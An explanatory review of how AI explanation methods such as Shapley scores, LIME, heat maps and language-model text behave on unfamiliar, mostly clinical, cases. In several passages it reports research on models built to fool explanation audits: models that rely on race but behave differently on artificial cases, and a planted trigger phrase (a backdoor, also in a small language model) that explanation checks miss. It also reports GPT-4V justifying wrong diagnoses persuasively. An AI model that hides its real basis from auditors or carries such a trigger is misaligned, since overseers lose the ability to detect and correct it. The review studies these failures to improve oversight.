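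Interventional scores were wrong for about a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. On-manifold scores were wrong far less often. The errors came from splicing together values from different cases. If a normal case has readings near 0, replacing some of them with readings near 1 from another normal case creates a combination that looks like an outlier.

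These outliers were in the detector's training data, so they are edge cases, not out-of-distribution ones. The researchers could also calculate the on-manifold scores from the exact formulas that generated the data, and no hospital has such formulas for its patients.

A test on real data suggested that interventional scores can also miss a model's indirect use of an input. The researchers trained a network on 49,000 people from the 1994 US census to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They then trained it further with a penalty for responding to a person's sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of people, so it was presumably inferring sex from other inputs. Its interventional score for sex was zero, while its on-manifold score stayed close to the original network's.

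### What the realistic version costs

The first drawback of on-manifold scores is that they can credit an input the model doesn't use, as Chen and colleagues found with body mass index. Model A ignores sedation, yet sedation gets half the credit. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) object to on-manifold scores for this reason in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*. A doctor who reads the chart might conclude that waking the patient would lower model A's score, but it wouldn't.

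The realistic version doesn't make the explanation reliable either when the patient is unlike the training data, because the last step in the formula always uses the model's output for that patient, and that output is an extrapolation. The table compares the two versions for the sedated patient and the awake one. No training patient matches the awake patient, so the table uses her actual score for "both inputs known".

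| Patient | Version | Model A: ventilation, sedation | Model B: ventilation, sedation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1), familiar | Interventional | 0.5, 0 | 3, −2.5 |
| (1,1), familiar | On-manifold | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| (1,0), unfamiliar | Interventional | 0.5, 0 | 3, 2.5 |
| (1,0), unfamiliar | On-manifold | 0.75, −0.25 | 3.25, 2.25 |

The on-manifold charts no longer match for the awake patient, because the models give that patient different scores. Model A's chart also shows the lack of sedation lowering the score, although it has no effect on Model A's score.

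On-manifold scores also require an estimate of what the unknown inputs look like among people who share the known ones, and for a rare patient there are few such people or none. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a problem with the simplest estimate, which averages the model's output over everyone in the dataset who matches the known inputs exactly. Suppose a woman in the dataset has ten measurements, and nobody else shares any of her exact values. Once one measurement is known, she is the only match, so v jumps from the overall average to the model's output for her, and that first measurement gets all the credit. Each measurement comes first in a tenth of the orders, so each gets exactly a tenth of the credit, however the model uses it. For a new patient who matches nobody, the estimate cannot be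 computed.

To avoid exact matching, Frye and colleagues train either a generative model to fill in plausible values for the missing inputs or a second network to predict the original model's output from an incomplete set of inputs. The second network was more accurate in their tests and needed about a tenth as many runs of the original model. But Yeh and colleagues prove that its best possible fit on a finite dataset is the exact-match average, so a very flexible network can end up with the same fault as exact matching. Strong limits on the network's flexibility may prevent this. Yeh and colleagues also note that the generative model's samples aren't guaranteed to keep the patient's known values.

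Clinicians can't always tell from a software label which version they are looking at. Tree SHAP, the standard method for models built from decision trees, has an option that estimates missing inputs from the way the training cases passed through the trees. When Frye and colleagues tried this option on data from a survey of drug use, the scores roughly followed the interventional ones, even though the option's description suggests an on-manifold method.

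Two groups have tried to combine the versions. Taufiq and colleagues keep the splices but discard any outside a chosen region of realistic cases. Their definition requires the patient to be inside that region, so patients outside it get no scores. For the ventilated, sedated patient, it again gives both inputs 0.25, because every remaining splice is a real kind of patient.

Yeh and colleagues instead multiply each output by how common that combination of inputs is. If the comparison patient is (0,0), both inputs then get an attribution of zero in both models for the awake ventilated patient, because such patients never occur in the data. These zeros would be a useful sign that the case is unfamiliar, but they don't explain the score of 6. Taufiq and colleagues similarly object that multiplying by frequency explains a different function from the one the model computes.

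### The case for each version

Researchers have argued over the two versions for years, and Sarpong and Commey summarise the main positions. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional scores for almost all purposes, because conditional scores mix an input's effect on the model with its association with other inputs. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional scores for risk management, because splices can produce implausibly large scores for closely related inputs, such as Model B's 3 and −2.5.

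Interventional scores are suited to finding out how the model's output would change if one input were different, and conditional scores to finding out how much a measurement reveals about the likely output among real patients. For tree-based models, Sarpong and Commey suggest reporting interventional scores by default and discussing conditional ones when inputs are related for a structural reason.

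For unfamiliar cases, the implausible chart may be more useful to a developer. Scores of 3 and −2.5 on an ordinary patient show that model B balances two large opposing weights and will go badly wrong if a patient has one treatment without the other. The on-manifold chart doesn't show this. But for a doctor treating the sedated patient, model B's chart is misleading. Interventional scores aren't a dependable warning for developers either, since they made the census network look as if sex no longer mattered.

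### LIME and other attribution methods

LIME, the other common attribution method in clinical studies, does not use the Shapley formula, but it also runs the model on artificial cases. It makes many altered copies of the patient's data, runs the model on each and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. Without a simplification penalty, LIME would recover model B's weights of 6 and −5, but only from altered copies that have one treatment without the other.

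MAPLE, a variant that Sarpong and Commey describe, fits the linear model to real training patients instead, using decision trees to choose which patients count as similar. But in the ventilator example every real patient has x₁ = x₂, so weights of 1 and 0 fit the data exactly as well as weights of 6 and −5.

Because LIME and SHAP rely on artificial cases, a dishonest developer can make both produce misleading explanations. Taufiq and colleagues describe work by Slack and others, who built models that relied solely on a sensitive attribute such as race for real people but behaved differently on artificial cases. The resulting explanations showed no contribution from that attribute.

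Methods based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in an input, have related problems. Integrated Gradients adds up this sensitivity along a straight line from a reference image to the patient's image. If the reference is a black image, the line passes through dim x-rays unlike any in the training data. A plain gradient does not use this line, but it can miss an input whose effect has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the function 1 − e^(−5x). Raising x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.99, but the slope at 1 is only 0.03, so the gradient makes x look almost irrelevant. A patient's extreme measurement can easily fall on a similarly flat part of a model's response.

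Sarpong and Commey trace these disagreements to five choices that users rarely see:

| Choice | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for an input to be unknown |
| Reference | Which case the patient is compared with |
| Path | Which intermediate cases lie between the reference and the patient |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered copies count as nearby |
| Conservation rule | How credit passes backwards through a network |

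One paper concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Even correctly calculated scores can depend on the reference input chosen for comparison. If a model multiplies two inputs and both equal 1, Integrated Gradients gives each input a score of ½ when the reference is (0,0), but gives them scores of 0 and 1 when the reference is (1,0). The paper also cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Different choices of method or reference can produce such disagreement on familiar cases too, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the patient is unusual.

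### Two models that pass every test equally well

Models A and B matched on every training case, and a better set of tests might not separate them. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove that for some pairs of models no test of predictions can do so until the patients change. Their separation theorem covers every check that uses only the inputs, the true answers and the model's outputs on the test cases. These checks include accuracy, calibration (whether a predicted 20% risk comes true 20% of the time) and coverage (how often a set of likely labels contains the true one).

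By the theorem, two models can match exactly on all such checks while their explanations differ by almost any amount. If the patient population then changes, one model's accuracy can also fall below the other's by any amount under 50 percentage points.

The proof constructs such a pair with a dormant input, meaning one that is zero for every test case. Suppose a risk model has an input for "has an artificial heart pump", and nobody in the test data has one. Let s(x) be the first model's raw score, which gives the pump a weight of zero. The second model is a copy that gives the pump a weight W:

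$$s'(x) = s(x) + W \cdot \text{pump}(x)$$

The pump input is 0 for every test patient, so W × 0 adds nothing and the two models' scores are identical. Any figure calculated from the scores is also identical. But the models' weights differ by W, and so do their gradients. Suppose W is 3 and the first patient with a pump is otherwise average. The first model gives him log-odds of −2.5, or a risk of 8%. The second adds 3, which raises his risk to 62%. If enough patients with pumps arrive and W is large enough, the second model's predictions flip and its accuracy falls.

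Shakhovska and colleagues tested the argument on an artificial dataset with W set to 8. The two models had the same accuracy (82.4%), coverage (88.2%) and calibration error, but the second model's accuracy dropped to 41% once the dormant input became active. The result holds approximately when the input is nearly dormant instead of exactly zero. The checks then differ slightly, but the explanations still differ a lot.

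In this proof, "explanation" means the model's weights or gradients, which the paper scores by their similarity to those of a trusted reference model. The second model's gradients are perfectly faithful to the second model, and they show that it is a different model. A SHAP chart would not show this until the first patient with a pump arrived. Until then, the pump's attribution for any test patient is 3 × (0 − 0) = 0, and splicing in values from other patients can't change that, because no patient in the data has a pump. In the ventilator example, the interventional charts did differ in advance, because both inputs varied among the training patients.

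The theorem also doesn't show that such inputs are common in deployed models. Shakhovska and colleagues describe their construction only as a proof that such a pair exists. Ordinary training doesn't push up the weight on an input that is always zero. A penalty on large weights would shrink the weight on the pump input to zero, and without one, a neural network would normally keep the small random weight it started with. A large dormant weight is more likely to come from sabotage, or from an input that was rare in training and became common later.

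The paper tests sabotage directly on a model that predicts which posts readers will forward most, using posts from Telegram channels that report on the war in Ukraine. The researchers added a rare phrase to up to 80% of the heavily forwarded training posts, so that the model learned to treat the phrase as a sign of popularity. At the 80% level, adding the phrase to an unpopular post made the model classify it as popular 88% of the time, up from 28%. The sabotaged model still looked better than the clean one, because accuracy on matching validation data rose from 73% to 89% and coverage stayed at 90%.

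The distance between the sabotaged model's weights and the clean model's grew from 0.10 to 0.18 on the paper's scale. This is evidence for looking inside the model, but the sabotaged model would still have passed, because the paper's limit for an acceptable explanation is 0.20.

Explanations did worse in a similar test on a small language model. The planted phrase had its intended effect almost every time, but coverage on clean text barely changed, and an audit of the explanations on clean text also missed the phrase. The audit never ran the model on text containing the phrase, just as a hospital can't examine charts for a kind of patient it has never had.

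### The competence envelope and its monitor

Shakhovska and colleagues propose that developers map the conditions under which a model passes both a prediction check and an explanation check, which they call the competence envelope. In their main tests, coverage has to be at least 88% and the explanation's distance from the reference at most 0.20.

Models trained on Telegram posts from January 2026 were tested on posts up to May. With 2,400 training posts, coverage fell from 93% to 82% as the news changed. With only 300 training posts, coverage in January was still 91%, but the distance was 0.33, so only the explanation check flagged a problem. The pattern was similar for Reddit posts about the climate.

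For unfamiliar cases, though, the explanation check added nothing in these tests. The reported distance is the same every month, presumably because it is calculated from the model's weights, which don't change when new cases arrive. The distance can show that a developer had too little data, but it can't show that today's patient differs from last year's patients.

The main tests include only one medical dataset, which contains measurements from breast tumours. The researchers simulated unfamiliar cases by testing on tumours increasingly far from the bulk of the training data. For the most distant group, coverage fell to 73% and 64% for two widely used tree-based models, against a target of 90%, but stayed at 97% for a plain logistic regression. Coverage measures predictions, not explanations, but the results suggest that how badly a model extrapolates depends a lot on its type.

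The paper also describes a monitor that estimates, without knowing the true answers, when a model has left its envelope. It combines how different the new inputs are, how stable the explanation is and how uncertain the model is. The researchers tested it on the Telegram and Reddit posts, not on patients. Its rank correlation with the true error was 0.60 for Telegram and 0.90 for Reddit, where 1 would mean it ranked the periods exactly right by error.

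Each correlation is calculated from only five time periods. A random ordering would give a correlation of 0.60 or higher about one time in six, and 0.90 or higher about one time in 24. On Telegram, the monitor's reading stayed flat or fell slightly from March to May, while the true error rose from 28% to 35%.

When the model answered only the half of posts that the monitor rated safest, its error fell from 29% to 19% on Telegram and from 32% to 23% on Reddit. The paper's introduction reports the Reddit result as a 28% reduction.

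The two correlations come from a supplementary table that uses only one of the three signals, the model's average uncertainty, so they don't show that explanations helped. They also depend on the model becoming less confident on cases far from its training data, which the softmax formula doesn't guarantee.

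## How much do explanations degrade on unfamiliar cases?

To find out how much explanations worsen, researchers have to score the explanations themselves, because a model's accuracy doesn't measure their quality. For heat maps, they often change parts of the image in order of the importance the map assigns them and record how the model's output changes.

### The deletion and insertion tests

Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, describe two such tests, which Petsiuk and others proposed in 2018. The deletion test works like this:

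1. Divide the image into regions and rank them by the heat map's values, with the most important first.
2. Black out the top region, run the model again and record its score for the label it originally chose.
3. Black out the next region as well, and continue until the whole image is black.
4. Plot the scores against the share of the image that is black, and calculate the area under the curve.

If the map marks the regions that the model used, the score drops early and the area is small, so a low result is good. The insertion test instead starts from a blurred copy of the image and sharpens the regions in the same order, so the score should rise early and a high result is good.

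Suppose a model gives an x-ray a pneumonia score of 0.9, and the image has four regions. Blacking them out in the order one map ranks them lowers the score to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, for an area under the curve of about 0.28. Another map ranks the regions in reverse, and the score falls to 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, for an area of 0.65. The deletion test favours the first map because its area is smaller.

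Both tests use only the order of the regions. Gomez and colleagues made versions of one map that ranged from a broad smear to a small bright spot but kept the same order. Every version got the same result, though a doctor might read the smear and the spot quite differently.

### Why the tests can mislead

A half-blackened x-ray is an unfamiliar image, so masking raises the same problem as the spliced patients used for Shapley values. When the score drops, the cause may be the loss of evidence the model was using, or it may be an odd response to the black squares. Gomez and colleagues examined a network's internal representations of 100 bird photographs as more of each image was masked. With 40% of the image masked, the representations were already far from those of ordinary photographs. Blurring also moved them away, though apparently less far.

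Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the choice of masking matters on breast MRI. They trained a classifier on a public collection of 1,022 single-breast scans and ran the deletion test on 116 held-out scans. They removed regions in four ways: filling them with black, with white or with the darkest value in the scan, or using attention masking, which makes the network ignore them. Attention masking is possible because the network is a transformer, which processes an image as separate patches. The table gives the deletion results, where lower is better, for three heat map methods and for a random order.

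| Way of removing regions | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

The same maps of the same scans look no better than chance when tested with black squares, but are clearly better than chance when tested with attention masking. The squares were darker than anything in the test scans, so they probably ruined the prediction wherever they were placed. A hospital that ran only the black-square test might discard a useful explanation method.

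These scans came from the same collection as the training data, so the test gave misleading results on familiar cases. The classifier was also weak, choosing the correct label from three options 57% of the time.

A good score on a faithfulness test is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong heat map that can beat leading methods on existing tests. It also reports that different tests often rank the same methods differently.

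### Birds and everyday objects

In *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (2025), Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan ran both tests on paired sets of familiar and unfamiliar images, none of them clinical. The familiar images are photographs of birds. The unfamiliar sets are a different bird collection, pictures of things other than animals, and the original bird photographs with noise and distortion added to simulate unfamiliar cases. Each explanation is a small group of image regions that together account for the prediction.

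The table compares the existing method with the researchers' repaired version, using the way of dividing images that gave the best scores.

| Images | Insertion, existing | Insertion, repaired | Deletion, existing | Deletion, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar birds | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Different bird collection | 0.523 | 0.556 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| Non-animal pictures | 0.311 | 0.349 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
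| Distorted birds | 0.368 | 0.380 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

According to the paper's introduction, scores drop by up to 40%. The table shows larger drops in insertion scores on two of the three unfamiliar sets: 57% for the non-animal pictures and 49% for the distorted birds. The drop for the different birds is 28%.

But the deletion scores also fall, and on that test a lower score is better. A drop in the model's confidence would lower both scores. If a model gives a familiar bird a probability of 0.9 and an unfamiliar one 0.45, and both curves have the same shape, the insertion and deletion scores would both halve even though the explanations were equally good. Gomez and colleagues describe a version of the tests that divides each curve by its highest point, which would remove this effect. Gupta and colleagues describe no such correction, so some of the reported fall probably comes from lower confidence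 rather than worse explanations.

Their repair, which requires no retraining, tries to steer the explanation towards regions where the model is stable. It adds random noise to the model's weights several times, with more noise for images further from the training average, and measures how sensitive the output is at each layer. If the sensitivities differ from those for training images, the method treats the model as uncertain and gives the regions lower scores. The repair recovered about 16% of the lost insertion score for the different birds, 9% for the non-animal pictures and 3% for the distorted birds. In a second experiment, on finding objects in pictures, it raised the insertion scores but usually made the deletion scores worse.

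### Scores that rise on unfamiliar text

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, expected explanations to become less faithful on unfamiliar data but often found the opposite. They trained a language model to judge whether reviews were favourable, then explained its judgements on reviews from other sources. One of their tests, comprehensiveness, resembles the deletion test in that it removes the words the explanation ranks highest and measures how much the prediction weakens. On this test, a higher score is better.

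For a model trained on Yelp reviews, an attribution method called DeepLift scored 0.04 higher than random word removal on other Yelp reviews and on each of two sets of film reviews. DeepLift scored 0.16 on Yelp and 0.21 and 0.23 on the film reviews, while removing words at random scored 0.12, 0.17 and 0.19. Both methods scored higher on the film reviews because the model's predictions there were easier to change, whichever words were removed.

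Some explanations did no better than chance. When a model trained on musical instrument reviews was tested on grocery reviews, an attention-based method scored 0.22, compared with 0.27 for random removal.

One method, which multiplies attention by its gradient, beat chance on every dataset. When a model trained on one set of film reviews was tested on two new sources, the method's lead over chance grew from 0.20 to 0.31 and 0.27. For a model trained on another set, the lead shrank from 0.32 to 0.19 and 0.24. So explanations don't always get worse on unfamiliar data, at least for this method and for text. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend comparing every score with a random baseline, but Gupta and colleagues' results don't include one.

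### An earlier warning, and an attempt to train it away

Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, trained models to name animals in wildlife-camera photographs from some locations and tested them on photographs from others. The explanation fidelity of Grad-CAM maps fell by a quarter, from 0.778 at familiar locations to 0.584 at new ones. The drop was smaller with two training methods designed to keep predictions accurate in new places (0.742 to 0.597, and 0.612 to 0.520).

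In the paper's examples, the maps sometimes marked tree branches even when the model named the animal correctly, though such maps may still be faithful to how the model made its prediction.

Li and colleagues proposed a remedy, distributionally robust explanations, that changes the model during training. The method blends two photographs of the same kind of animal from different locations and explains the model's output for the blend. Training adds a penalty if this explanation differs from a blend of the two separate explanations. A second penalty stops the model from avoiding the first by spreading importance evenly over the whole picture. Accuracy at new locations rose from 46% to 53%, which suggests that the models relied less on the scenery.

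### Increasing the unfamiliarity in steps

These studies compare familiar cases with unfamiliar ones, but they don't vary how unfamiliar the cases are. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, varied the degree of unfamiliarity for a small artificial network. They explained the network with a dictionary, a second model that describes the network's internal activity as a combination of a few learned directions, each of which ideally stands for a recognisable concept.

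A dictionary that has learned only from familiar inputs covers the directions that the network uses for those inputs. On unfamiliar inputs the network may use others. Lim and colleagues define the faithfulness gap as the distance between the two sets of directions:

$$\Delta = \lVert \Pi_{\text{OOD}} - \Pi_{\text{dec}} \rVert_F$$

Here Π_OOD is the projection onto the directions most active for the unfamiliar inputs, and Π_dec is the projection onto the dictionary's main directions. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the simplest case, each set has one direction and the angle between them is θ. The gap is then √2 sin θ, and the dictionary misses a fraction sin²θ of the squared activity, which is 3% at 10 degrees and 25% at 30 degrees.

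In the experiment, the team gradually changed the inputs from familiar to very unfamiliar. As the inputs became less familiar, the gap grew steadily and the dictionary described the network's activity less and less accurately. The team's geometry-adaptive explainer kept the gap near zero throughout by rotating the dictionary towards the new directions and then refitting it. It needs a sample of unfamiliar inputs but not their correct labels.

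However, a small gap does not guarantee a faithful explanation. The team also tested GPT-2, an early language model, on prompts designed to provoke false statements. To score faithfulness, they removed the features that the dictionary ranked highest and measured how much the output changed. Rotating the dictionary cut the gap from 7.63 to 0, but the faithfulness score fell from 0.74 to 0.44. The complete method left a gap of 1.59 and scored 0.96. The steady growth in the controlled experiment is therefore good evidence about the geometry, but weaker evidence about whether the explanation correctly identifies what drove the output. None of this work used clinical data.

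### Chest x-rays at a new hospital

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested explanations on x-rays from hospitals outside the training data. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on x-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States, then tested them there, at Stanford Hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The diseases were the same at every site, so these cases are less unfamiliar than cases of a new disease would be.

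The researchers scored each heat map by its enrichment:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the map's total that falls in the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

If 80% of the map's total lies in a chest that fills half the image, E is 1.6. A map spread evenly over the whole image has an E of 1.

The change in explanations varied by model, hospital and finding, so no single percentage describes how far they worsened. For the convolutional network, average enrichment barely changed between hospitals, but within individual findings the maps were less concentrated on the chest for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and more concentrated for none. For the transformer, average enrichment rose at Stanford, while in Hanoi it fell for four findings and rose for two.

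Results for the position of the map's peak were also mixed. The convolutional network's peak fell inside the radiologists' marked area for 49% of findings at the training hospital, 54% at Stanford and 33% in Hanoi. The mix of findings differed between sites, which could explain some of the variation.

An odd map was also a poor sign that the model had made an error. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models flagged were false alarms. The convolutional network's enrichment separated true alarms from false ones with an AUC of 0.48 at the training hospital, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. The model's confidence did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.61 to 0.69. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of the network's alarms lowered the share of false ones from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50%.

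At the training hospital, after the team adjusted for the model's confidence, predictions whose maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong, whereas in Hanoi they were more often right. A warning rule fitted at the training hospital therefore worked worse in Hanoi when it included enrichment. Much of this reversal probably came from differences in which findings each hospital had. An odd explanation may still deserve a second look, but these results give little support to an automatic alarm based on where the map highlights.

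Enrichment measures only which part of the image the map highlights, not whether the map is faithful to what the model used. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) argues that researchers should report localization and faithfulness separately. Its example is an MRI collection in which a model can classify tumours from information outside the tumour, so a map centred on the tumour could be unfaithful. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) checked the position of heat maps and whether covering the marked patches changed the output. Every medical image-and-language model it audited failed at least one check, while ordinary chest x-ray classifiers passed all the checks.

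### Gaps between groups of patients

Explanations can also be worse for some groups of patients than for others. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measures fidelity, which is how closely a simple explanatory model reproduces the original model's outputs. The fidelity gap is the difference in fidelity between groups.

The paper's medical data came from 21,139 intensive care patients, and the models predicted death. LIME's agreement with the original model differed by only 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points between men and women. The largest gap between the sexes appeared when a small decision tree stood in for a logistic regression. The tree's fidelity, measured by AUC, differed by 8.1 points, compared with a 3.6-point gap in the original model's performance. The most dramatic figure comes from data on law students, where LIME's agreement with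 a neural network was 21 points below average for the worst-served racial group.

SHAP showed no gap when it used every input, but only because its scores always add up to the model's output, however it divides that total among the inputs. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited SHAP to fewer inputs. Clinicians often see only a short list, such as the three factors in the Australian intensive care prototype.

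Both sexes were in the training data, so this is not a test of performance on unfamiliar patients. The group with the worst results was not always the smallest, so a shortage of training cases can't be the only cause.

Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram, as many tumours do, and can hide them. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, examined 1,345 mammogram images with cancer, almost half of them of dense breasts. The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell on or within 5 mm of the cancer in 44% of dense breasts and 58% of others.

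Much of this gap came from differences in the kinds of cancer. Tiny calcium specks, which are harder for the maps to locate than solid lumps, made up 59% of the lesions in dense breasts and 32% in the rest. After Jaheen adjusted for this and similar differences, the gap shrank from 14 percentage points to about 8, and it was no longer statistically significant once he corrected for the number of tests. The classifiers also relied less on the cancer itself in dense breasts, so the maps may have done worse there partly because they accurately showed what the classifiers were using. Any comparison of familiar and unfamiliar patients needs the same kind of adjustment, because the unfamiliar patients may also have diseases that are harder to locate.

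### Stability depends on the method as well as the model

A drop measured with one explanation method may not appear with another. Elangovan and Ting (2026) make this argument in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, using three chest x-ray networks, each with an AUC above 0.99. They compared heat maps from early and late in training, using only the 2,430 x-rays that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. They measured stability as the overlap between the two maps, where 1 means the highlighted areas are identical.

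| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

The most stable network is InceptionV3 with one method and DenseNet201 with the other. For COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap was 0.72 with LayerCAM and 0.40 with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting want anyone who claims stability to name the method used, though they don't insist that methods agree.

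Their experiment varied the networks but not the patients, so it doesn't measure the effect of unfamiliar patients. But their warning applies to studies that do. Li and colleagues found the fall in wildlife photographs using Grad-CAM, and other methods might give a different figure. Chapagai and colleagues partly avoided this problem by repeating some of their analysis with LIME and SHAP, which reproduced the change of direction in Hanoi.

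### What researchers have measured on patients

The table separates the medical evidence from the rest.

| Study | Data | Were the cases unfamiliar? | What the study scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapagai and colleagues | Chest x-rays | Yes, from new hospitals | Position of the map, and whether it revealed errors |
| Jaheen | Mammograms | No, groups within one collection | Position and faithfulness |
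| Balagopalan and colleagues | Intensive care records, and non-medical data | No, groups within each dataset | Agreement with the original model |
| Poolpol and colleagues | Breast MRI | No | Faithfulness under different kinds of masking |
| Elangovan and Ting | Chest x-rays | No, the networks changed | Overlap between maps |
| Gupta and colleagues | Birds and everyday images | Yes, some of them simulated | Faithfulness |
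| Li and colleagues | Wildlife photographs | Yes, from new locations | Explanation fidelity |
| Chrysostomou and Aletras | Reviews | Yes, from new sources | Faithfulness |
| Lim and colleagues | An artificial network and language models | Yes, simulated for the artificial network | Geometry and faithfulness |

None of the five medical studies compares faithfulness on familiar and unfamiliar patients. The studies that make that comparison used photographs, text or artificial data, so we can't tell from them how much less faithful a heat map becomes when a model trained on adults reads a four-year-old's x-ray.

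The 40% figure is for images of birds and everyday objects, so applying it to patients is a guess until someone tests it. Researchers could do this with existing data by running an adult-trained model on x-rays of adults and children with the same diseases, removing regions by attention masking, and comparing each map's removal order with a random one. They would also need to correct for the model's lower confidence on children.

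## Do written explanations from language models fail differently?

When an x-ray is unlike the training data, the heat map sometimes looks wrong, for example because it highlights the area outside a child's chest. That warning is unreliable, but a written explanation may give no warning at all. A language model has learned from vast amounts of competent prose to produce words that fit the ones before them, so its grammar and medical vocabulary stay good even when the diagnosis is wrong.

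It also matters which model writes the text. Some language models make the diagnosis and explain it themselves. In other tools, an image classifier makes the diagnosis and passes its label to a separate language model, which writes the reasons afterwards. The probability that the second model writes a particular text is then

$$p(t \mid x, \hat{y}) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} p(t_k \mid t_1, \dots, t_{k-1}, x, \hat{y})$$

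Here x is the image, ŷ is the classifier's diagnosis and t_k is the k-th of the text's n words. Because the diagnosis is one of the inputs, the language model normally generates reasons for it even when it is wrong. The language model has no access to the classifier's calculation, so its text can be faithful to the classifier only by chance. It can only list reasons someone might give that diagnosis to that image.

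### A second model that justifies the first

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested this arrangement on photographs of skin. Their own classifiers made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, wrote the explanations. The figures below come from the December 2025 preprint of the study, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026.

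The researchers gave GPT-4V the classifier's diagnosis and asked it to explain the reason for that diagnosis. They told it to list only criteria it was certain of and to say nothing else. They did not ask it whether the diagnosis was right, so readers saw only the case for the diagnosis.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The classifier was right about ten of the 12. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of help. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no help.

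| What people saw | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction with a Grad-CAM heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Prediction with similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Prediction with text from GPT-4V | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Text explanations helped most when the classifier was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. They had the best overall result only because the classifier was right five times out of six. Compared with the prediction alone, they added 4.8 points when the classifier was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If those differences stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, text would be worse than no explanation whenever the classifier was right less than 58% of the time (6.5/(4.8 + 6.5)). A classifier that is right 83% of the time on familiar cases could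 easily fall below 58% on unfamiliar ones.

One of the photographs showed a dysplastic nevus, a benign mole with an irregular appearance. The classifier labelled it melanoma, and GPT-4V described it as meeting the standard melanoma criteria for symmetry, border and colour. For example, it wrote that "The shape of one half does not match the other half". That may well be true, because these moles are often lopsided. A reader who checked the sentence against the photograph could find it accurate and become more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

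Xu and colleagues report that the written explanations rarely contained invented signs, but often cited criteria that the photograph met only partly or unclearly. The lay participants were poor at telling good explanations from bad ones. Three dermatologists rated all the explanations. When the prediction was correct but the explanation was rated low, text raised accuracy by about 12 points more than heat maps did.

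A convincing text of this kind probably gives even less reassurance than a sensible-looking chart, because GPT-4V wrote reasons for whatever diagnosis it received.

### What happened to the physicians

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians did a harder task. They saw 12 photographs of skin diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each, with the same four kinds of help. The classifier was correct about 79% of the time.

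Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. Help from the classifier raised their accuracy by 21.5 percentage points on average. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 points with text, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Accounts of the published version emphasise different parts of this result. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same two gains as the preprint and adds that the difference between them was not significant. So the study gives no good evidence that text helped physicians reach the right diagnosis, and only weak evidence that it hindered them.

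When the classifier was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed, whichever explanation they saw. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, reports the same result for the published version. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to wrong advice because they check the explanation against what they already know.

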